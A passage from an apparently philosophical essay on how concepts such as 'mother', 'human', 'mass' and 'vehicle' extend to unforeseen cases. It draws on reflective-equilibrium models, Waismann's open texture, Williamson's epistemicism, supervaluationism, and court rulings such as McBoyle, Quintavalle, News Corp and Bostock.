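- *Account*, A(C, T), is how closely her commitments match what the theory implies.
- *Systematicity*, S(T), is higher when fewer principles have more consequences.
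- *Faithfulness*, F(C | C₀), is how well she has kept to her initial commitments C₀.

The overall score is a weighted sum, in which the three weights add up to 1:

Z = α_A·A(C, T) + α_S·S(T) + α_F·F(C | C₀)

The program picks the theory that scores best with the current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues leave open who should set the weights, but note that the method could seem quite arbitrary if each person may set her own.

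One of their examples has seven sentences. The first implies the third, fourth and fifth and rules out the sixth. The second implies the fifth, sixth and seventh and rules out the fourth. Someone who begins by accepting the third through seventh can end up with either the first or the second as her only principle. The two end states score equally well, and a random choice determines which one the program reaches. If she begins by rejecting the sixth but still accepts the other four, she ends up with the first as her principle.

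### Do different starting points lead to the same place?

In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) used this model to test how often people with different views would come to agree. He generated 13,000 random networks of arguments, each with seven sentences and their negations, and gave each network two random sets of initial commitments. He counted only *full* equilibria, in which the theory implies exactly what the person accepts and no other combination scores higher.

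Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 77% of those led to only one. In 2,444 networks, each of the two starting points had a single end state, and in 648 of these networks (27%) the two end states were the same.

People who don't reach the same end state may still move closer together. Freivogel calls two sets of commitments compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% before adjustment to 31% after, although 17% of the pairs that began compatible ended up incompatible.

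He then took 30 networks and tried all 2,186 possible starting points in each. In a typical network, about 870 of them reached a full equilibrium, but these led to only 22 different end states, so the method excludes most combinations of views. But in all 30 networks, every sentence belonged to some end state and its negation to another. If "Grace is the mother" had been one of the sentences, some starting points would have led to accepting it and others to rejecting it.

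These figures don't predict how often real people would agree. Freivogel's sentences had no content, and his simulated people started from random views and never talked to one another, whereas real speakers already share most of their judgments about mothers. But Freivogel expects more realistic problems, with many more sentences, to produce more ties. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model in which every member of a community is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but they found it surprisingly hard for the community to converge on a few equilibria.

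Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify more than one view. That is reasonable as a claim about justification, but if two people are equally justified in extending "mother" in opposite ways, coherence hasn't determined which extension is correct.

### Holding some claims in place

In Thagard and Verbeurgt's model, coherence alone doesn't favour a set of beliefs over its exact opposite. If someone rejects everything she accepted and accepts everything she rejected, W stays the same, because the swap doesn't change which pairs of claims are on the same side and which are on opposite sides. So if the two facts about Ellen and Grace weren't held fixed, the view that Ellen is the mother would tie with a view on which Grace is the mother but didn't give birth, and Ellen didn't supply the egg.

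Thagard and Verbeurgt reply that a good system gives priority to the results of observation and experiment, though it can still reject a result that fits badly with everything else. Baumberger and Brun likewise argue in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding* that reflective equilibrium requires more than a coherent position.

Observation is a good check when people are wrong about the facts. Suppose the clinic mixed up its embryos and the child isn't genetically Ellen's. The mistake would spread from "mother" to "grandmother", "heir" and the child's medical history. These claims would all support one another, but a DNA test could expose the mistake. But in *Johnson v. Calvert*, both sides agreed about who had supplied the egg and who had given birth. Each side's case included those facts, so they couldn't show which side was right.

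Settled practice could decide more cases, because people have long-standing rules about inheritance, custody and consent. But it can also preserve a mistake. In the American slave states, the laws of sale and inheritance treated enslaved people as property. Anyone who extended "person" to fit those laws would have had a reason to exclude enslaved people.

Someone also has to decide which neighbouring concept to revise. Quine recommended disturbing the existing system as little as possible, but people can disagree about which change disturbs it least. The California court could have accepted both women's proofs of motherhood by recognising two mothers, but it kept the rule that a child has only one. In 2013 the state's legislature allowed courts to recognise more than two legal parents if stopping at two would harm the child, so the number of parents was less fixed than it had seemed.

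### "Person", "animal" and "citizen"

If surviving Neanderthals are human, the Universal Declaration entitles them to recognition as persons and to a nationality. If they aren't, people might class them as animals in the everyday sense, which excludes humans, and the law might then allow others to own or hunt them. Each set of claims is coherent, just as it was coherent to call either woman the child's mother and make the child her heir. To choose between them, we need a neighbouring concept whose application to Neanderthals is already settled on other grounds.

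"Person" is the most promising neighbouring concept. We could find out whether Neanderthals keep promises, understand blame and give evidence truthfully. If they do, people would soon make contracts with them and hold them responsible for any they broke, which would fit badly with calling them animals. Neanderthals might then count as citizens too, since the United States Constitution gives citizenship to all persons born in the country and subject to its jurisdiction. And if every person is human, Neanderthals would also be human.

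But we could instead drop the link between "person" and "human". The law already treats companies as persons. John Locke defined a person as a thinking being that can reason and reflect, and a man as an animal of a certain form. By his definitions, a parrot that could reason would be a person but not a man. We can't settle by observation whether to keep the link. Thagard and Verbeurgt admit that it isn't obvious what could support a coherence-based ethical judgment, such as the judgment that people may eat some animals but not people.

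Someone could therefore accept that Neanderthals are persons but deny that they are human. She would then have to hold either that some persons lack human rights or that some beings who aren't human have them. Most people would probably find the first view harder to accept. If they chose the second, "human" in "human rights" would cover Neanderthals even if "human" in a biology textbook did not.

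## Where the criteria leave a case open: ignorance or no fact

People may have good reasons for letting "human rights" cover surviving Neanderthals, but those reasons don't show that the phrase covered them all along. The purpose of human rights is a reason to include them, some definitions of a species exclude them, and whether they are enough like us depends on how much weight each similarity and difference gets. There may already have been an answer that nobody has found, or there may have been none, so that people have to supply one.

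### Waismann's cat and his gold

Waismann introduced open texture to attack the idea that a statement's meaning is the method for verifying it. He imagined someone checking whether there is a cat next door. She opens the door, strokes the animal and makes it purr. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. She could call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. Waismann thought that her concept of a cat didn't determine which description to use, because "most of our empirical concepts are not delimited in all possible directions" (quoted in Shapiro and Roberts).

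In his second example, chemists discover a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for it, but emits a new sort of radiation. They could rule that nothing with this radiation is gold. But if the next odd sample emitted it only on some days, they would need another rule.

Waismann thought that new doubts about how to apply an empirical word could keep arising forever. Ogleznev (2022) explains in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* that Waismann held definitions of empirical words to be incomplete because descriptions of empirical things are. The lengths of a triangle's three sides describe it completely, since its other geometrical properties follow from them. But a description of a cat always leaves something out, and a detail added later may raise a doubt that no rule anticipated.

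The terms "heap of sand" and "tall" have borderline cases that everyone can foresee. Waismann said more accurate rules can remedy this kind of vagueness but not open texture.

Philosophers have since defined open texture in several ways, and Vecht (2020), in *Open texture clarified*, notes that they disagree about which concepts have it. Zayton (2022), in *Open texture, rigor, and proof*, compares three definitions. In 2006 Stewart Shapiro called a concept open-textured if there are cases where a competent, rational speaker may acceptably say either that it applies or that it doesn't. This definition covers heaps as well as strange cats. Shapiro and Roberts later moved the focus to possible new objects. John Horty's definition concerns descriptions. If a description gives good reason to call something a cat, someone can always add a detail so that it no longer does.

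Zayton thinks Horty's definition fits the cat story best, because the same animal is there throughout and only the description becomes more detailed. But a new detail can also reveal a mistake. In one of Zayton's examples, a thing that looks, moves and purrs like a cat turns out to be an advanced robot. If robots aren't cats, the observer was wrong, and her concept already settled the case.

### Unforeseen cases that are already settled

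The same objection applies to Waismann's own examples. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises him for confusing meaning with knowledge and for assuming that people draw boundaries only by giving definitions. If "gold" already applied to whatever has the atomic structure of the familiar samples, chemists who discovered the radiating substance would need to examine its atoms rather than make a rule. Shapiro and Roberts reply that words like "gold" work this way only in worlds sufficiently like ours. This reply defends Waismann's claim about every conceivable case but makes it less relevant to cases that people might actually meet.

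According to Margalit's *Open Texture*, Waismann's reason is that we can't envisage all the situations in which we might apply a word. But it can be clear whether a word applies to a case nobody foresaw. Nobody in 1700 foresaw helicopters, but "cat" clearly doesn't apply to them. The gigantic cat is also a weak example of an unsettled case, since most people would probably still call it a cat, just as they would still call a child human if she grew to three metres. Surrogacy is a better example, because established uses of "mother" support different answers about who the mother is.

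### Williamson's argument that there is an answer

Williamson would say that even "mother" has a definite extension, whether or not anyone can find it. Domosławski (2022) sets out his argument, which starts from two principles:

- If an utterance says that p, it is true if and only if p.
- If an utterance says that p, it is false if and only if not p.

These principles are closely related to the *T-schema*, whose instances include "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". Suppose a woman says that Neanderthals are human. By the law of excluded middle, a basic law of classical logic, either Neanderthals are human or they aren't. If they are, what she said is true by the first principle, and if they aren't, it is false by the second. The same reasoning applies to anything anyone says, so everything anyone says is either true or false, a result called *bivalence*.

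Bivalence implies that "tall" has a sharp boundary. In a line of people ordered by height from clearly short to clearly tall, there must be a shortest person of whom "tall" is true. Williamson argues in his *Précis of "Vagueness"* that his view starts with an advantage over its rivals because it preserves both classical logic and the principles about truth.

The proof doesn't mention height or any other scale, so it also applies to Neanderthals. Someone who thinks the Neanderthal case is unsettled might object that the woman didn't say just one thing, because nothing settles which of two meanings "human" has. But we can use the word as she did and report that she said Neanderthals are human, and the proof then works.

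A better reply is to accept the conclusion but deny that it shows much. According to Domosławski, Vann McGee and Brian McLaughlin, who think vagueness is indeterminacy, accept a notion of truth that obeys bivalence but distinguish it from *determinate* truth. On their view, we can say that the woman's statement is true or false, but there may be no determinate fact about which. So the proof doesn't show whether vagueness is ignorance or indeterminacy, and Williamson also has to explain what we are supposed to be ignorant of and why.

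### Why nobody could find the boundary

He explains this by saying that knowledge requires a margin for error, or *safety*, which means that someone knows something only if she couldn't easily have been wrong about it.

Williamson's *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri* uses the example of Jack, a man with just little enough hair to count as bald. What "bald" means depends on how people use it, and they could easily have used it a little more strictly. The word would then have had a slightly more demanding meaning, which Williamson writes as "bald*", and speakers wouldn't have noticed the difference. "Jack is bald" would have been false, even though Jack's scalp would have been the same. So someone who actually calls Jack bald is right by luck and doesn't know that he is bald.

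Besides safety, the explanation has to assume that meaning depends on use, that use could easily have been slightly different, and that such small differences could move the boundary by amounts speakers can't detect. On this view, as Yli-Vakkuri (2016) puts it, a borderline case is simply one where there is a special obstacle of this kind to our knowing the answer.

It is less clear that "human" fits these assumptions. "Member of *Homo sapiens*" and "member of a people who care for one another and teach their children" differ far more than "bald" and "bald*", and any speaker can tell them apart once someone states them. If existing use clearly favoured the first, a few looser conversations about humanity would not have changed the meaning to the second, so the belief that Neanderthals aren't human would be safe from this sort of error. Williamson's account would then not explain why careful,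 well-informed people still don't know the answer.

An epistemicist can reply that small changes sometimes have large effects. In the surrogacy example, raising the weight of the egg from 3 to 4 turned a tie into a win for Ellen. If use supports the two readings of "human" almost equally, a slight change in use could have switched the word from one reading to the other. That would have changed whether the word applied to every Neanderthal at once, and nobody would have noticed, because there were no Neanderthals to classify. Williamson also accepts that the differences in meaning relevant to mathematical knowledge can be much larger than those relevant to vagueness.

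The reply works for near ties. Where use clearly favours one reading, the epistemicist could say instead that nobody knows all the facts about use or how they determine meaning. But nobody knows all this about the word "cat" either, and people still know that it applies to ordinary cats. Machina and Deutsch (2002), in *Vagueness, ignorance, and margins for error*, argue more generally that some forms of vagueness don't fit Williamson's model of inexact knowledge.

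Epistemicism also has an odd consequence when someone later decides an open case. Suppose a parliament rules that Neanderthals are human. The ruling either agrees with what "human" already meant or changes its meaning, but nobody could tell which. The parliament can't have discovered the old answer if it was unknowable, though it may have chosen correctly by luck.

### Meaning without enough use to fix it

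McGee and McLaughlin ask why anyone should expect use to be precise enough to favour exactly one boundary. The way people use "tall" doesn't seem to favour a boundary at 1,803 millimetres over one at 1,804. Williamson answers that falsehood is the default in a perfect tie, so a word doesn't apply to a case unless use supports applying it strongly enough.

This default would mean that Neanderthals aren't human. But "nonhuman" is an ordinary word too. If its use is equally divided, the default also implies that Neanderthals aren't nonhuman, which makes them human. To avoid the contradiction, the epistemicist would have to explain why the default applies to "human" rather than to "nonhuman".

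In "Semantic Sovereignty" (2012), Stephen Kearns and Ofra Magidor deny a more basic assumption, which most philosophers accept. This is *semantic supervenience*, the claim that if two possible worlds are alike in every non-semantic respect, words mean the same in both. If Kearns and Magidor are right, two communities could have the same history, surroundings and habits of speech, and yet "human" could cover Neanderthals in one and exclude them in the other.

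A mathematical example makes this seem less strange. The number −1 has two square roots, which mathematicians call *i* and −*i*. If someone swapped the two throughout algebra, every theorem would remain true. So it is hard to see what in mathematicians' use of "*i*" could make it name one root rather than the other.

Hattiangadi (2017) also rejects supervenience. She cites Kearns and Magidor's argument as showing that it fails if the non-semantic facts include only qualities such as mass and height, not facts about which individual is which. *Semantic Supervenience* (Gasparri 2021) defends supervenience, the orthodox view. It compares their attack to the familiar arguments that two beings could be physically alike but differ in what they experience.

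If meaning can be independent of use, an epistemicist no longer has to explain how use fixes one boundary. A moderate version of this view might hold that use rules out most candidate boundaries and a basic fact about meaning determines which of the rest is correct. That fact would make no difference to anything people said, wanted or could observe. A parliament deciding whether Neanderthals have human rights could not discover it, and it is hard to see why the parliament should defer to such a fact.

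### Newton's "mass"

*Supervaluationism* is the best-known view on which borderline cases have no hidden answer. A *sharpening* of a language makes its words precise without changing how they apply to clear cases. Supervaluationists count a sentence as true only if it is true on every admissible sharpening, which is also how partial reference treats Edwin's sentences about "aves". Hartry Field used partial reference in 1973 to interpret Newton's word "mass".

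Relativity distinguishes two quantities that Newton had no reason to separate. A body's *rest mass* m₀ doesn't depend on its speed. Its *relativistic mass* increases with its speed v:

m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

At 60% of the speed of light, a body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. At the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, rest mass and relativistic mass differ by only about five parts in a billion, so Newton could not have told them apart by anything he measured.

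Newton believed that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity and that its mass is the same at any speed. In relativity, the first belief is true of relativistic mass and the second is true of rest mass. Field concluded that Newton's word "mass" referred partly to each quantity and that no fact made it refer to just one.

| Sentence | "Mass" means rest mass | "Mass" means relativistic mass | Result |
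|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun has more mass than the Earth | True | True | True |
| A: Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True | Neither |
| B: Mass is the same at any speed | True | False | Neither |
| Both A and B | False | False | False |
| At least one of A and B | True | True | True |

The last two rows show how this differs from giving doubtful sentences a third truth value. Neither of Newton's beliefs was false on its own, but their conjunction was false whichever quantity we take him to have meant.

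Physicists now usually reserve "mass" for rest mass. For a supervaluationist, this decision completed the old concept, because it made sentence B true without making any previously true sentence false. If physicists had instead decided to use "mass" for volume, they would have changed the concept, since it would no longer have been true that a lead ball has more mass than a slightly larger cork one.

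Armstrong treated inertial mass as a concept with a single real successor. His view has some support, because rest mass also satisfies the first principle if "momentum" and "velocity" stand for the four-dimensional quantities that relativity uses. But this defense requires showing that Newton's "velocity" already meant the four-dimensional quantity, and his use of the word doesn't seem to settle that either.

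Field's example is unusually simple because a later theory supplies two precise candidates. For other words, it can be hard to say which sharpenings are admissible. In *Clouds and conceptual analysis*, Justin D'Ambrosio considers whether manipulation has to be deceptive. He thinks ordinary English leaves a "cloud" of candidate concepts, some requiring deception and some not, and that no counterexample can definitively rule any of them out. Whether a candidate belongs in such a cloud can itself be a borderline question. The supervaluationist can fairly reply that people don't need a complete list of sharpenings to see that two of them disagree, but she still can't say exactly where the unsettled cases begin.

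Her view also requires her to restrict proof by cases, a rule of logic that mathematicians use constantly. If truth is truth on every sharpening, then "Neanderthals are human" entails "Neanderthals are definitely human", and "Neanderthals are not human" entails "Neanderthals are definitely not human". Ordinary proof by cases would then let us infer that Neanderthals are either definitely human or definitely not human, which she denies. McGee and McLaughlin answer that the restriction doesn't affect mathematicians, because their vocabulary is precise.

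### Going either way without error

Mathematical words were not always so precise. Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, uses the history of "polyhedron", which the philosopher Imre Lakatos retold as a classroom dialogue. Euler conjectured that any polyhedron with V corners, E edges and F faces satisfies

V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 is 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside has twice as many of each, so the total is 4. Some of Lakatos's students say that such "monsters" aren't polyhedra. Others accept them and look for a more general theorem. Shapiro thinks that nothing mathematicians had said or done by then determined who was right, and that they learned a great deal about geometry from both responses.

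He concludes that communities resolve open texture by *semantic choice*. On his 2006 definition, a competent speaker could have called the hollow cube a polyhedron or refused to, without being mistaken either way. His definition is more permissive than standard supervaluationism, on which neither answer would have been true.

Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, also rejects Williamson's position, dismissing the defences of it as "merely tours de force". He counts a case as definite if, when two people give conflicting verdicts, at least one of them must have fallen short in some way, such as by misjudging the evidence. In a borderline case, both may be beyond criticism. Like Williamson, however, Wright denies that borderline cases are gaps between truth and falsity.

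This fits the two towns that met Neanderthals in different ways. An epistemicist has to say that one town is wrong even if everyone in both has reasoned well and knows all the relevant facts. A careful person with a faulty thermometer can also be wrong about the temperature, but then we can explain the error and replace the thermometer. Nobody can identify a corresponding fault in either town.

Shapiro separates open texture from cases in which accepted principles conflict. People once believed that a part is always smaller than the whole, and also that two collections are the same size if their members can be paired off. The even numbers are only part of the whole numbers, but each whole number pairs with its double. In his theory of infinite collections, Georg Cantor kept the pairing principle and gave up the other. Paolo Mancosu has shown that mathematicians could consistently have done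 the reverse, though the resulting theory is less elegant. Surrogacy is more like this than like Waismann's cat, because the law accepted two proofs of motherhood and they identified different women.

Shapiro thinks a dispute over a concept calls for a choice only when the word expresses no determinate concept. People should then design one for a purpose. If the concept was fully determinate all along, as Kurt Gödel held about the mathematical concept of a set, they need to analyse it. If the word expresses two determinate concepts, they need to distinguish them. "Human" seems to call for a choice, because neither "member of the species" nor "member of a people with a certain way of life" is itself determinate.

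LaPorte thinks that scientists who reclassified whales made the meaning of "fish" more precise. Shapiro argues that after such a choice, there may be no fact about whether the meaning has changed. He follows Waismann, who asked whether "time" changed its meaning when people learned to measure it, and answered that "same meaning" is "too blurred an expression" to settle the question. Shapiro seems right about some cases, but the supervaluationist's test still helps with others, because a choice that makes a clear truth false has changed the concept.

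Ball, in *Relativism, Metasemantics, and the Future*, gives later decisions a larger role. Like Jackman, he thinks that what people do after an assertion helps determine what it meant, and he includes their willingness to take it back. Suppose a biologist says today that all humans are *Homo sapiens*, and she and her colleagues withdraw the claim after meeting Neanderthals. On Ball's view, their withdrawal would help determine that her claim was already false when she made it. Shapiro could allow that she had made no mistake, since she was free to use "human" either way when she spoke.

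## How courts apply old statutes to unforeseen things

A judge has to decide whether a word covers something new, while an ordinary speaker who isn't sure can usually put off deciding. If a statute punishes people who steal a "vehicle" and the defendant stole an aeroplane, the court has to convict him or let him go. Judges in the higher courts also have to give their reasons, and those who disagree write dissents, so the law reports show how trained people have argued over the same word and the same new thing. The reported cases aren't a fair sample of new cases, because people rarely pay lawyers to argue about easy ones.

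### Vehicles in the park

The most famous example is a hypothetical one from Hart's (1958) *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, in which a rule forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that a general word must have a core of standard cases, or nobody could use it to make a rule. He called the debatable cases around this core the *penumbra*. Deduction can't settle them, because a judge can apply the rule to roller skates only after deciding whether they are vehicles. The judge has to choose, and Hart thought she should do so in light of the rule's social aims.

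On a rival description, those aims are part of the rule, and a judge who follows them only draws out what was "latent" in it. Hart thought this view couldn't be refuted, because it is a proposal about what to call a rule, but he gave two reasons for not accepting it. First, it is less mysterious to say that laws are incomplete and judges complete them rationally. Second, the rival description suggests that every case is as open to argument as the penumbral ones, and then rules would no longer control what courts decide.

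Fuller (1958) replied to Hart in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* that judges rely on a rule's purpose even in easy cases. We know that the rule keeps a noisy car out of the park because it would do so whether its aim was quiet or the safety of people out walking. Fuller then imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary speech, so Fuller was attacking Hart's account of a word's core meaning, not of its penumbra, as Schauer (2008) points out in *Vehicles in the Park*.

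Fuller's other example is a law that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. One man, waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, dozes off sitting upright. Another settles down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but an officer arrests him before he falls asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined only the second man would be unfaithful to the law.

These examples are good evidence that judges shouldn't always apply a rule to everything its words cover. They are weaker evidence of what the words cover. The first man was asleep, and someone who wants to let him off can admit that and still say the law needs an exception for tired passengers.

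Hart later accepted that a rule's obvious purpose can settle a case that its words leave open, but the purpose may be unsettled too. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he considered whether a rule banning vehicles from a park applies to a toy car with an electric motor. The people who made the rule wanted a quiet park, but they had never weighed quiet against the pleasure of children who play with such toys. When a court weighs the two, it makes the rule's aim more definite.

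In the same book Hart called this feature of rules their "open texture", borrowing Waismann's term. Waismann's examples were cases nobody had foreseen, whereas a bicycle in a park is easy to foresee. Zeifert thinks the difference is one of degree. Waismann needed extreme examples to refute a theory of meaning, while Hart needed only ordinary ones to show that judges can't decide every case by deduction. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that the two men described different phenomena. Waismann's German phrase means "porosity of concepts", and the English translation dropped the word "concepts", which made it easy for lawyers to apply the phrase to law in general. People can doubt how a rule applies without doubting how its concepts apply. For example, an ambulance is clearly a vehicle, but a park-keeper might well doubt that the rule keeps one out.

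### Dworkin's right answers

Ronald Dworkin denied that judges in hard cases have to choose in the way Hart described. One of his examples was *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a young man had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under his will. New York's statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance because nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin argued that principles like this are part of the law even though no legislature enacted them, so judges still have law to apply when no rule settles a case.

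Dworkin imagined a judge called Hercules, with unlimited time and ability, who finds the principles that best fit and justify the whole legal system and decides each case by them. He thought exact ties would be so rare in a developed legal system that nearly every hard case has a right answer.

Dworkin's strongest argument was that "there is no right answer" is itself a claim, and that disagreement among lawyers doesn't establish it, because they may only be uncertain. He was right to insist on this difference between underdetermination and indeterminacy. But Hercules also has to decide what makes one justification better than another, and how much fit to give up for a better one. A second Hercules with different political convictions could build a different theory from the same statutes and precedents. Dworkin accepted this and held that one of them would be wrong, because he thought moral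 and political questions have right answers too. Anyone who doubts that has much less reason to accept his view of hard cases.

### An aeroplane in Oklahoma

In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the US Supreme Court heard McBoyle's appeal against his conviction for transporting a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma. A 1919 Act made it a crime to take a stolen "motor vehicle" across state lines, and defined the term to include cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane propels itself and doesn't run on rails. The trial court sentenced McBoyle to three years in prison and a $2,000 fine, and an appeal court upheld the conviction.

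The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes accepted that "vehicle" can mean a conveyance on land, on water or in the air, and that Congress sometimes used it that broadly. But he thought that in everyday speech the word calls up a picture of something moving on land. He also pointed out that several states had similar statutes about motor vehicles that clearly concerned things on the ground, and that a 1930 tariff law expressly excluded aircraft from its definition of a vehicle.

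Holmes's remaining reasons have little to do with the word. He argued that a criminal law should give fair warning in language ordinary people understand, and that judges shouldn't extend it by guessing that Congress would have used broader words if it had thought of aeroplanes. Congress could easily have thought of them, since Holmes noted that they were well known in 1919, though nobody had mentioned them in the debates. I think Hart was right to put the case in the penumbra, because Holmes needed the fair-warning argument to choose between two readings that English allowed.

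### Nurses and cloned embryos

In *Royal College of Nursing of the United Kingdom v. Department of Health* (1981), the House of Lords had to apply the Abortion Act 1967 to a procedure that really was unforeseen. The Act protects people from prosecution "when a pregnancy is terminated by a registered medical practitioner". In 1967 the established methods were surgical, but by the 1970s doctors could induce an abortion with a drug. A doctor inserted a catheter, and a nurse then started the flow of the drug and adjusted it for up to thirty hours. The doctor remained on call but might never return. The nurses' professional body asked whether this was legal.

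Lord Wilberforce began with what Parliament knew in 1967 and set out a test for anything that came later. Courts may apply an Act to new facts if they belong to "the same genus of facts" as those the Act was about, or if the Act has a clear purpose that can be fulfilled only by extending it. Courts should be more reluctant to do so if Parliament meant the Act to be restrictive, and much more reluctant if the new thing is "different in kind or dimension". They must never ask what Parliament would have done and supply the answer themselves.

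He thought the nurses' part in the procedure was unlawful by this test, because Parliament had wanted doctors to carry out abortions and the subject was too controversial for judges to extend the Act. He also noted that other medical statutes expressly covered people acting on a doctor's directions, but Parliament had left those words out of this one.

Lord Diplock, in the majority, thought the Act was meant both to allow abortion on broader grounds and to make sure it was skilful and hygienic. The Act generally required treatment in a hospital, where staff work as a team, so he thought it was enough for a doctor to prescribe the treatment and remain in charge throughout. He added that if "terminated" referred only to the miscarriage itself, everyone involved in the one or two per cent of treatments that failed would have committed a crime. The judges held by three votes to two that the procedure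 was lawful.

Lord Wilberforce dissented, but later judges adopted his test. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 regulated embryos outside the body. It defined an embryo as a "live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", according to ICLR's *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*, a law reporter's summary. Scientists then found they could produce an embryo without fertilisation by replacing the nucleus of an unfertilised egg with one from another cell. Bruno Quintavalle, a campaigner for the Pro-Life Alliance, argued that the Act didn't cover such embryos.

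The High Court agreed with Quintavalle in *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)* (2001), because the definition required fertilisation. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2002). It thought Parliament had wanted strict control of all such research for ethical reasons, and it was willing to strain the wording but not to contradict it. The House of Commons Select Committee on Science and Technology's *Fifth Report* records that Quintavalle lost again in the House of Lords. In their 2003 judgment, the Law Lords treated "where fertilisation is complete" as fixing when a fertilised egg starts to count, not as part of what an embryo is.

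Lord Wilberforce's test helps judges decide how cautious to be, but not which genus to use. A cloned embryo belongs to the same genus as embryos created by fertilisation if the genus is living human embryos, but not if it is things produced by fertilisation. Parliament had no reason to choose between these in 1990. The Act's purpose gave the judges a good reason to prefer the first, which is why *Quintavalle* seems easier than the nurses' case.

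### Newspapers without paper

The same test led to the opposite result in the UK Supreme Court's *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue* (2023). Since the 1970s, British law had set the value added tax on "newspapers" at zero. From 2010 News Corp sold digital editions of *The Times* and *The Sun* with much the same content as the printed ones. It argued that the zero rate was meant to promote literacy, knowledge and informed public debate, and that a digital edition does this just as well.

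Lords Hamblen and Burrows, writing for the majority, looked at what "newspaper" meant in 1975, because European law didn't allow Britain to extend its exemptions after that year. They thought a newspaper was then a printed, physical object that people could read without owning a device. People would have called a newspaper shown on a television screen in 1975 television news. Newspapers with colour photographs, or printed on some new material instead of paper, would still qualify, but digital editions differed in kind. The purpose of the exemption couldn't decide the case, because a rolling online news service serves the same purpose and nobody calls it a newspaper.

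Lord Leggatt agreed with the result but not with this account of the word. He thought "newspaper" had two equally natural senses, a narrow one that requires print and a broad one that doesn't, since a reader could say "I read my newspaper on a tablet" without giving the word a new meaning. He also thought it didn't matter that digital editions were new. Whether a rule about vehicles covers skateboards doesn't depend on whether skateboards existed when the rule was made.

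He said that a court must not change a word's meaning, though the things the word applies to can change. The House of Lords had held that "bodily harm" in an Act of 1861 could include psychiatric illness, because judges should apply an old meaning using up-to-date science. But a statute of 1487 that required a jury of "twelve sad men" shouldn't be read as requiring unhappy jurors, because "sad" then meant sober and discreet.

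Applying an old word to a new thing needn't change its meaning, as Lord Leggatt says, but the old meaning may not be definite enough to settle the case. On his own account it wasn't in News Corp's case, since he decided against the company partly because courts read tax exemptions strictly. Victorian judges had treated bicycles in a similar way. In 1879 a court held that a bicycle was a "carriage" under a law against furious driving, and in 1880 another held that it wasn't one under a law about road tolls. Lord Halsbury later explained that laws protecting the public deserve the widest scope and taxing laws don't. This is a sensible way to run a legal system, but it makes the extension of "carriage" depend on the type of statute.

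The table shows how each level of court answered. Only the last court disagreed in *McBoyle*, but in the other cases the judges reversed one another in both directions or split early on.

| Case | Question | First decision | Appeals | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *McBoyle* | Is an aeroplane a "motor vehicle"? | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Royal College of Nursing* | Has a doctor "terminated" the pregnancy if nurses give the drug? | Yes | No | Yes |
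| *Quintavalle* | Is a cloned embryo an "embryo"? | No | Yes | Yes |
| *News Corp* | Is a digital edition a "newspaper"? | No | Yes, then no | No |

### Textualists against textualists

*Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) is more revealing than a disagreement between judges who use different methods, because both sides claimed to be textualists. Textualists interpret a statute by what its words meant to the public when it was enacted, not by what legislators hoped to achieve. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against someone because of that person's sex. Employers had dismissed two men for being gay and a woman for being transgender, and the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this was unlawful.

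Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, asked whether the employer would have acted differently if the employee's sex had been different. He reasoned that an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but keeps a woman who is attracted to men, treats him worse because he is a man. It didn't matter to Gorsuch that few people in 1964 expected this result. Justices Samuel Alito and Brett Kavanaugh argued in separate dissents that nobody in 1964 would have understood discrimination because of sex to include discrimination because of sexual orientation. Kavanaugh accused the majority of combining the literal meanings of separate words and missing the ordinary meaning of the phrase.

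Both sides were willing to assume that "sex" meant biological sex, so its extension wasn't in dispute. They disagreed about whether a rule covers everything its terms logically imply or only what its first readers would have recognised. The principle of following ordinary meaning doesn't settle that question, since each side could claim to follow it.

### Testing how people read rules

*An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, 2020) tested which of these approaches people favour. Participants read stories in which someone broke a rule's text, defeated its purpose, did both or did neither. In Fuller's example, the memorial truck breaks the text but arguably doesn't defeat the purpose. Both factors affected whether participants thought someone had broken the rule, but text had more influence. Purpose mattered more when conditions encouraged quick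 judgments, and text mattered more when they encouraged analysis.

*Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism* (Hannikainen et al., 2022) extended this work to fifteen countries, with 5,794 participants across all its studies. People again tended to follow the text, though the strength of this tendency varied a good deal between countries. Legal experts followed the text more than laypeople did and gave less weight to whether they thought the act was wrong. In another of the studies, rewarding pairs of people for giving the same answer without communicating made them rely more on the literal meaning.

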